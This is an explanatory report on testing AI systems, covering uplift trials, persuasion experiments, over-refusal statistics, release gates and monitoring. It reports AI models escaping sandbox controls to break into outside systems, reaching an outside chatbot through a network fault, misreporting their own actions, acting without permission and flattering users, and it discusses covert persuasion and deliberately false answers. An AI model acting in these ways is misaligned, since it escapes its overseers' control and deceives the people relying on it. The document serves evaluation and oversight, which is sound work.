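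The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

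This null result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Because so few people finished, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this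 analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But participants may not have made the best use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work to the AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. METR points out that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial can therefore underestimate what the model will eventually make possible.

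One popular explanation of the result was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no text can teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another likely cause in the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and in their last attempt only 29 people used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task.

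The people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so we can't tell from the 41% how the others would have done with better advice. But the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This suggests that some of the apparent safety in the 2025 result came from hallucinations. Wrong answers hinder attackers who can't recognise them, just as they hinder honest users, so making a model more accurate removes this accidental protection. Developers therefore need to test knowledge and uplift again when accuracy improves, even if the model refuses as often as before.

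### Uplift on a computer

AI made a much larger difference in an experiment that needed no laboratory skills. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computing tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models from 2025 raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds.

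The novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. But on most benchmarks, AI models working alone did better than the novices with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. A test of the model alone would have overestimated what novices could get from it, much as in the Oxford trial of medical advice.

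These results probably look so different from Active Site's mainly because answering exam questions about biology takes different skills from doing biology. Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. An equally overconfident attacker could waste months on a plan that doesn't work.

In computer security, a task on a practice network can come much closer to the real activity. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours.

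| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 |
| People who found weaknesses inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

Experts checked each reported finding against evidence from the session and removed duplicates, so people couldn't raise their scores with impressive reports of weaknesses that didn't exist. The results are strong evidence that AI helps people with some experience. They are weaker evidence about complete beginners, and about the most skilled hackers, since the best individual score came from someone without AI.

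The same AI agent also made one attempt without human help. It scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never got into the internal network. A developer that tested only the agent would have missed that people and AI together got further than either usually did alone.

None of the participants were trying to do harm, but those with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by those without it. Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts. A tester who looked only for malicious users would have missed these attempts, which could have affected other people's computers on a real network.

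### Comparing a new model with an old one

Uplift studies usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. That comparison gets less realistic as AI becomes part of ordinary internet use, and some developers now compare two models instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The participants did not know which model they had. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

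METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applied the same idea to a harmless task, making a program run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-times speed-up.

Comparing a model with others can show how much risk its release would add to what is already available. But if every company compares its model only with the latest rival, each step may look small while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if five releases in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by 20%, none may seem alarming, but together they multiply that chance by about 2.5. Occasionally comparing models with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the total increase.

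Cost and time also limit how often anyone can run such studies. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, during which companies launched four new leading models. METR therefore suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year, and developers can use the results to check the quicker benchmarks they run on each release.

### Tests of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study safely because researchers can measure opinions before and after a conversation and tell participants the truth at the end. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted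 about something unrelated.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and AI by about 21 pence.

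The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to replies of human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Persuaders who made more factual claims per conversation also changed more minds. The models used fewer extreme words, such as "completely", than people did, so such words can't explain these results, though they seemed to explain part of Claude's advantage in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues.

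The persuaders' claims were about equally persuasive whether they were true or false, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. Errors tend to make an AI's help useless for a laboratory protocol or a cyberattack, but a propagandist only needs answers that people believe. Fluency is therefore itself a dangerous capability for disinformation, and testers should measure the text's effect on readers instead of asking experts whether it is correct.

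The people in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 people in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

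The eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance (the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7). A more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a small, barely statistically significant effect.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in an answer about something else probably has much less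 effect than a whole conversation.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately afterwards. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If the 21-point effect shrank by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. This comparison is rough because the topics and countries differ and the effect of secret persuasion may fade too.

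The two studies also concern different actors. A campaign that sends messages to voters needs a persuasive model, while a company that wants to influence its own users also needs them to raise the relevant subjects and not notice the influence. People in the experiment noticed enough to rate the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept its instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more. A test of persuasion risk should therefore measure both how strongly a conversation changes opinions and how often such conversations take place.

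### Safeguards and refused legitimate requests

To test safeguards, a team needs people with time, skill and a reason to keep trying. These testers should work on the complete product, because a filter may block what the model would have answered. The team should report both whether anyone got harmful help and how much skilled effort it took. An expert should also grade any harmful answers the testers get, since those answers may be wrong. If nobody succeeds, the result shows only that these testers failed in the time they had, and it is still subject to sampling error.

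Such results are easy to overinterpret. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the figure counts people whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than a successful attempt. Many of the questions were also biology exam questions, which a model may be right to answer. Although the result isn't a proper test of the safeguards, it is a good reason to run one.

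Testers should pair every test of safeguards with a test of *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests. Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter may mostly block legitimate ones. Suppose a system receives 100,000 biology questions a day, of which 10 come from someone who means harm. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones will block 9 harmful requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

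Refusing some harmless requests may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not to prevent a prank. To decide, a developer needs to know how often the system blocks harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. To measure over-refusal, a team can collect real questions from nurses, students and security staff, and match each harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same technical words. A system that refuses both is reacting to the words rather than to the danger of the request. METR recommends introducing safeguards before they are urgently needed, partly so that developers can use customers' complaints to reduce false alarms.

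Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of giving users who seem suspicious plausible but false answers instead of refusing. A determined attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who believes a false answer could waste time on it. This might work against a novice, as the wrong advice in the Active Site trial suggests. But the 2,000 honest people in the example would then get well-written, deliberately believable errors every day. If the system refused, they would at least know that they needed another source.

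### Two ways to release a capable model

Developers that find dangerous skills in a model can remove some of the underlying knowledge or restrict who can use the model. Two releases from autumn 2026 illustrate these choices.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored only 33%.

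Moonshot had a good reason to change the model itself, because it published the weights in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A company can't control which filters other people use when they run a model on their own computers. But the drop in the score measures only a change in the model's knowledge. An uplift study would be needed to show whether people achieve less with the 81% model than with the 90.5% one. Removing the material may also make the model less useful to people who defend networks, which a test of legitimate security work could measure.

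Anthropic left the knowledge in place and restricted access to it. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable, which is available to everyone, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This arrangement can reduce the harm from over-refusal, because a hospital laboratory that Fable refuses too often may be able to use Mythos. It also means one test of knowledge covers both products, though each needs its own tests of compliance and safeguards. Much of the protection for Mythos comes from deciding who may use it, so testers should also check whether a false application would succeed and whether someone could misuse an approved customer's account. Anthropic could not offer the same protection if it published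 the weights.

### Scam shops in chatbot answers

Some misuse involves no harmful request. A scammer who sets up a fake online shop can profit if a chatbot sends customers there, even though only honest shoppers talk to the chatbot.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes one such test by the company Podqi, which *The Verge* first reported. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy them and whether they ship abroad. It then checked the answers for risky websites, including sites that impersonated real shops, used the names of closed ones or sold imitations. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

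Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned against it. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. The problem was worse for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional website, so a test of only famous brands would have underestimated it.

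The test did not follow real shoppers, so it doesn't show how many people lost money. But a confident recommendation gives a fake shop some of the trust that people place in the chatbot, and the experiments on reliance suggest that many people would not check the link. Refusal tests can't detect this problem, because the shopper's question is harmless. A team has to ask ordinary questions with web search switched on and check every link in the answers. The council could compare the links with a list of its own web addresses, to check that a resident who asks where to renew a parking permit isn't sent to a copy of the payment page.

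## When to test during development, and what a failed test should trigger

An accuracy or misuse test measures one version of a system at one moment. The next day, an engineer may rewrite the standing instructions, the supplier may update the model, or a scammer may put up a new copy of the council's payment page. Developers therefore need to plan which tests to repeat, when, and what to do if the system fails one.

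### A testing calendar

The table shows a possible calendar for a company that trains its own model and offers it to the public. The council buys its model from a supplier, so its calendar would start with changes to instructions, search and tools.

| Stage | Accuracy tests | User tests | Misuse tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Check 300 random documents for errors; search all data for test questions | None | Search all data for material the company wants to leave out | Head of data |
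| Training checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) | 500 questions each | None | 200 knowledge questions each; the full set after a jump in ability | Head of training; the safety team can pause |
| Each post-training change | 1,200 questions, the same for old and new versions | 10 experts use the new version for a day | 300 harmful requests and 300 matched harmless ones | Head of post-training |
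| Changes to instructions, search or tools | 500 questions, plus extra ones on the affected subject | 20 people try the changed feature | 100 requests that the change might affect; check links for scams | Product manager |
| Before staff use | 200 real work tasks, graded by hand | 30 volunteers in a closed trial | Attacks on safeguards; tests of whether the system exceeds its permissions | Safety group |
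| Before release | 2,000 questions nobody has used before | 350 people per version | All knowledge and safeguard tests; an uplift study if ability has grown | Senior managers, advised by the safety group |
| Staged release (to 1% of users, then 10%, then all) | 200 graded answers at each step | Interviews with 20 users at each step | Specialists attack the live product | Release manager, who can reverse the release |
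| Live use | 100 random answers a week; 200 fixed questions a day | A reliance experiment twice a year | Weekly review of suspicious use | A named person on duty |

These sizes are suggestions, not an industry standard. The figures of 1,200 and 2,000 questions and 300 harmful requests come from calculations in earlier sections. If each person sees one wrong answer, testing 350 people per version gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who follow it.

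Ideally, the people who decide whether to launch would lose nothing by delaying, but someone responsible for the business usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A company could use the same arrangement for accuracy. It should record each rejected warning and the reason for rejecting it, so that the board can later compare the warnings with what happened.

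Outside testers often used to see a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, citing an incident from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a pre-release test would never have taken place.

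OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains what changes between the stages. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of earlier programming work to see how it would behave. Once staff are using it, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and automated attacks, reviews the alerts from staff use and,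 for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

It makes sense to treat staff use as a stage with its own review, because companies might otherwise see it as just another test. But these reviews mostly cover misuse and models that go beyond their instructions. A model could pass them and still invent findings in research papers, so developers also need to test accuracy at the same points.

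### Fixed dates and triggers

Testing at fixed intervals is easy to organise, but faults can go unnoticed between tests. If a fault starts on a random day, a monthly test will find it after about 15 days on average. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, a fault that raises its error rate by one percentage point would produce about 1,500 extra wrong answers in that time.

Testing before every change can catch a fault before it reaches anyone, but only if the testers know about the change. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers. Accuracy can also fall without any change to the system, for instance when the council raises the price of a permit or more residents start asking questions in Polish. Tests run on a fixed schedule can catch errors caused by changes that nobody reported.

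OpenAI combines the two for the safety reports it publishes on its most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reassesses at least every six months whether to update them. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule probably provides most of the protection. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a test every six months could miss a whole model.

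Growth in a model's abilities should also trigger misuse tests. In August 2026, OpenAI saw early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, so it ran more evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the rating requires stronger safeguards.

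A developer can define this trigger in advance, for example as a 5-point rise on a private benchmark since the last full misuse test. The developer should measure the rise from that test, not from the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, ten 2-point rises would add up to 20 points without triggering another test.

After an incident, a team should retest the system and find out why its earlier tests missed the problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra among its reasons for tightening safeguards. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, which would require a safety check during training, long before there is a product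 to release.

### Setting a release gate

A *release gate* is a threshold, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists the main parts of a release-gate policy for severe risks: thresholds, the safeguards required at each one, and readiness to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. Fixing the threshold early matters because a team that has spent months on a new version will find it easy to explain away a disappointing score.

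The threshold, like the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, should reflect how much errors harm users. Suppose the council decides that its chatbot must be at least 90% accurate. If the passing score is also 90%, a chatbot whose true accuracy is exactly 90% will pass about half the time. The council could instead require the whole margin of error to lie above 90%, which on a test of 1,000 questions would mean at least 918 right answers.

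The number of attempts also needs a limit. If the pass mark is 90%, a system whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 9% chance of passing a 500-question test. If the team makes small changes and retests it with new questions each time, the system has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if the changes don't improve its accuracy.

*Regression tests* check whether something that used to work has become worse. Many teams approve a new version if the test finds no statistically significant decline, but this rule makes it easier for a worse version to pass a small test, because small tests seldom find significant declines. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable decline and require evidence that the real one is smaller. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points and the new version scores half a point lower than the old one. If the two versions' results differ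 on 6% of questions, the margin of error with 1,200 questions is about 1.4 points, so the true decline is probably no more than 1.9 points and the version passes. With 300 questions, the margin is 2.8 points, so the true decline could exceed the limit and the team would need to test more questions.

Small permitted declines can add up. If each of six updates makes the chatbot 1.5 points less accurate, all six could pass while its accuracy falls by 9 points. The team should therefore also compare every new version with a fixed older one.

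Accuracy, misuse and over-refusal need separate gates. If a team averages them, better answers about parking can make up for worse protection against fraud.

### Two OpenAI releases

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened.

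The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. So a team that tests changes separately also has to test them in combination.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automatic test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though they did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It had to choose between the experts' impressions and the good results, and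 it launched the update.

The good result with users was weak evidence, because training had already rewarded the model for answers that users liked. If that training had made the model more likely to flatter users, a test based on their approval was unlikely to reveal it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the release to 1% of them for the first few days would have limited the harm, but only if OpenAI had looked at more than user approval in that time.

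OpenAI later said that it would let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was expert judgement. This is an improvement, though experts may well have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine. A practical rule would be to run a quick, targeted test whenever experts have such a doubt. In this case, the team could have spent a day giving both versions 200 prompts in which the user states a false belief or a rash plan, and counting how often each agreed.

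In September 2026, warnings from OpenAI's researchers did stop a release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to carry on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

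Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor on each behaviour showed that it wrote more convincingly but was less truthful about its own actions. This combination is dangerous because a user who reads "I ran the checks and found no problems" has even less chance of noticing that the model ran none. An average of all its scores might well have favoured Astra despite this problem.

In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a guess rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, the highest among the leading models. The checks it passed before release, whatever they were, did not require it to abstain instead of guessing.

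### False alarms and how to confirm a failure

The more tests a team runs, the more likely it is that at least one will fail by chance. As with the 20 groups of questions described earlier, 20 independent tests with a 5% threshold have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Even one test run weekly with the same threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If most alarms are false, people will start to ignore them.

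One solution is to require stronger evidence before counting a test as failed. If each of the 20 tests has a 0.25% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk falls to about 5%, but the tests miss more real declines. Another solution is to keep the 5% threshold and repeat any failed test with new questions. The table compares these rules for tests of 1,200 questions that would normally have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point decline.

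| Rule | Risk of a false alarm in 20 tests | Chance of detecting a real decline | Average extra questions if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no retest | 64% | 80% | none |
| 0.25% threshold, no retest | 5% | 41% | none |
| 5% threshold, then a retest of the same size | 5% | 64% | 5% |
| 5% threshold, then a retest twice as large | 5% | 78% | 10% |

The larger retest is the best choice here. It removes most false alarms, keeps almost all the real ones, and adds little work because, on average, only one test in 20 needs repeating. The retest must use new questions, since the old ones may have been unusually hard for the new version by chance. It should also use a different grader if the first result depended on judgement.

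In practice, the tests won't be fully independent, because one change in tone can affect many of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is then usually below 64%, but several may occur together, so a team shouldn't assume that three failures are three separate pieces of evidence.

Some failures don't need statistical confirmation. If the system gives a tester usable instructions for a poison, that one answer shows that it can, and the team should block the release while an expert checks the answer. How urgently the team pauses should depend on the possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence.

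OpenAI adopted a rule like this for monitoring its training runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't need to prove that something is wrong before pausing.

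On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule was already in force, OpenAI acted more than an hour and a half late. Most of the delay came after the alarm, so a faster decision would have helped more than a more sensitive monitor. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

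Suppose an overnight test shows that the accuracy of the council's chatbot on housing benefit has fallen by 6 points after an update. The person on duty immediately restores the previous version for housing benefit questions or sends those questions to staff. The team then repeats the test with a new set of questions twice as large. If the decline shows up again, the team finds the cause, fixes it and adds the failed questions to the regression tests. The new version must then pass a complete test, because the fix may have damaged something else.

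### Faults that appear only in live use

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that the company's usual tests missed. The faults came from the computers and software that ran the model, whose weights had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages go there, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

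A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third sometimes made the system exclude the most likely next word. Anthropic had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024 and removed it in August because engineers thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. A regression test for the original problem might have revealed the deeper fault, but only if it had run with the particular configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests that triggered it.

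Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results varied too much by chance. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were contradictory and hard to link to any particular change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

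A larger benchmark would hardly have helped at first. Suppose every answer from a misconfigured server had been wrong, lowering accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Suppose also that 6% of results changed between runs anyway, half for the better and half for the worse. A team would then need about 8,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If only a quarter of the affected answers had been wrong, it would need about 120,000. A test that bypassed the live servers couldn't have detected the routing fault, however many questions it included.

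More specific checks take less work. A simple program can search every English answer for unexpected Thai characters, and Anthropic has added tests of this kind. A team can also record which server, model version and instructions produced each answer, then compare error rates across them. A fault that affects 0.8% of all answers may be obvious in the answers from one group of servers.

Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Sending the same 200 questions through the public product every day can reveal technical faults without anyone reading private conversations, but it can't show that users have started asking about something new. To find that out, a team needs a random sample of real answers, with personal details removed, and someone to check them against sources.

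If the team checks 100 answers a week and accuracy is 95%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for one week and 2 for four weeks combined. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample. Complaints and low ratings help find particular faults, but people can't complain about errors they haven't noticed, and they are most likely to miss errors that are well written.

### A full example: an AI system that prescribes acne treatments

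Suppose a company runs a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, with supervision decreasing in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

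If the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be about 0.6%. The table shows the chance of finding no errors at different true error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | almost 0% |

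A system that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of completing the first stage without making any. It would then make about four mistakes among the next 400 patients. The doctor would see these mistakes only afterwards, when some patients might already be using the wrong treatment. This is probably acceptable for an acne cream, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

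The table also shows why a gate shouldn't demand a perfect record. A system with an error rate of 0.5% has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 500 cases. If doctors make mistakes with 1% of similar patients, stopping the pilot at the first minor error would usually mean rejecting a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. It makes more sense to have one rule for serious errors, such as ignoring an allergy, and another for minor ones, such as recommending a slightly weaker cream than a specialist would choose.

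These calculations assume that the doctor notices every mistake. The doctor may miss some, because a wrong recommendation can look plausible and may follow dozens of correct ones. If doctors catch only 70% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 4.2% even when they find none in 100 cases. The organisers could measure how many errors doctors catch by adding invented patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions to the doctor's list during the first stage, when no prescription goes out without approval.

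Averages can also hide a risk to a small group. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, 500 cases would include about ten of them. Even if the system made the right decision for all ten, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as about 26%. The organisers could test the system on several hundred invented pregnant patients before using it with real ones, or send all pregnant patients to a doctor.

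The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect whether the system has become worse. Suppose a doctor checks 20 cases a week, and two errors within four weeks trigger a return to full review. If the error rate is still 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm in any four weeks is about 6%. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance of detecting the increase within four weeks is about 70%. A larger sample would detect it sooner.

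A record of 500 cases covers only the version that handled them. If the company replaced the model after the 500th patient, reviewing a weekly sample would be too little supervision, because the new model would have no record. A small change might need only a regression test on old cases, but a new model should start again with a doctor approving every prescription.

### The cost of testing, and training to the test

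Constant testing takes money, computing power and time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring will use about 20% of the computing power needed to run the models it watches, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

Delay can harm users too. Suppose a new version would reduce the council chatbot's error rate from 10% to 7%. At 10,000 answers a day, each day of testing before release would leave residents with 300 more wrong answers. Now suppose one update in ten has a hidden fault that would add 7,500 wrong answers before anyone noticed. A test that always found such faults would prevent an average of 750 wrong answers per update. It would be worthwhile if it delayed release by two days, which would add 600 wrong answers, but not by ten days, which would add 3,000.

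This calculation works for ordinary errors but not for severe misuse, where one failure could do more harm than years of small mistakes. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum waiting period for the most capable models. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a new version's weights and could then use that version only for safety testing for ten days, a period that might later grow to 90. A longer wait allows time for problems that are slow to appear, such as those that arise in long tasks or when many copies of a model work together. A company could spend most of a fixed wait doing nothing, but the rule removes the temptation to shorten the tests when a rival is about to launch.

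Most changes don't need a long test. A new greeting in the council's chatbot might need an hour of automatic checks, while a new model needs the whole programme. Large user tests and uplift studies therefore appear at only a few points in the calendar.

A more serious objection is that developers will train to the test. If the same 1,200 questions decide every release, engineers will learn which changes raise the score, even if they never train the model on the questions. Private questions and a separate set for final decisions help, but every failed attempt still gives developers some information about the test. They should therefore learn which kind of error caused a failure, but not see the questions from the final set.

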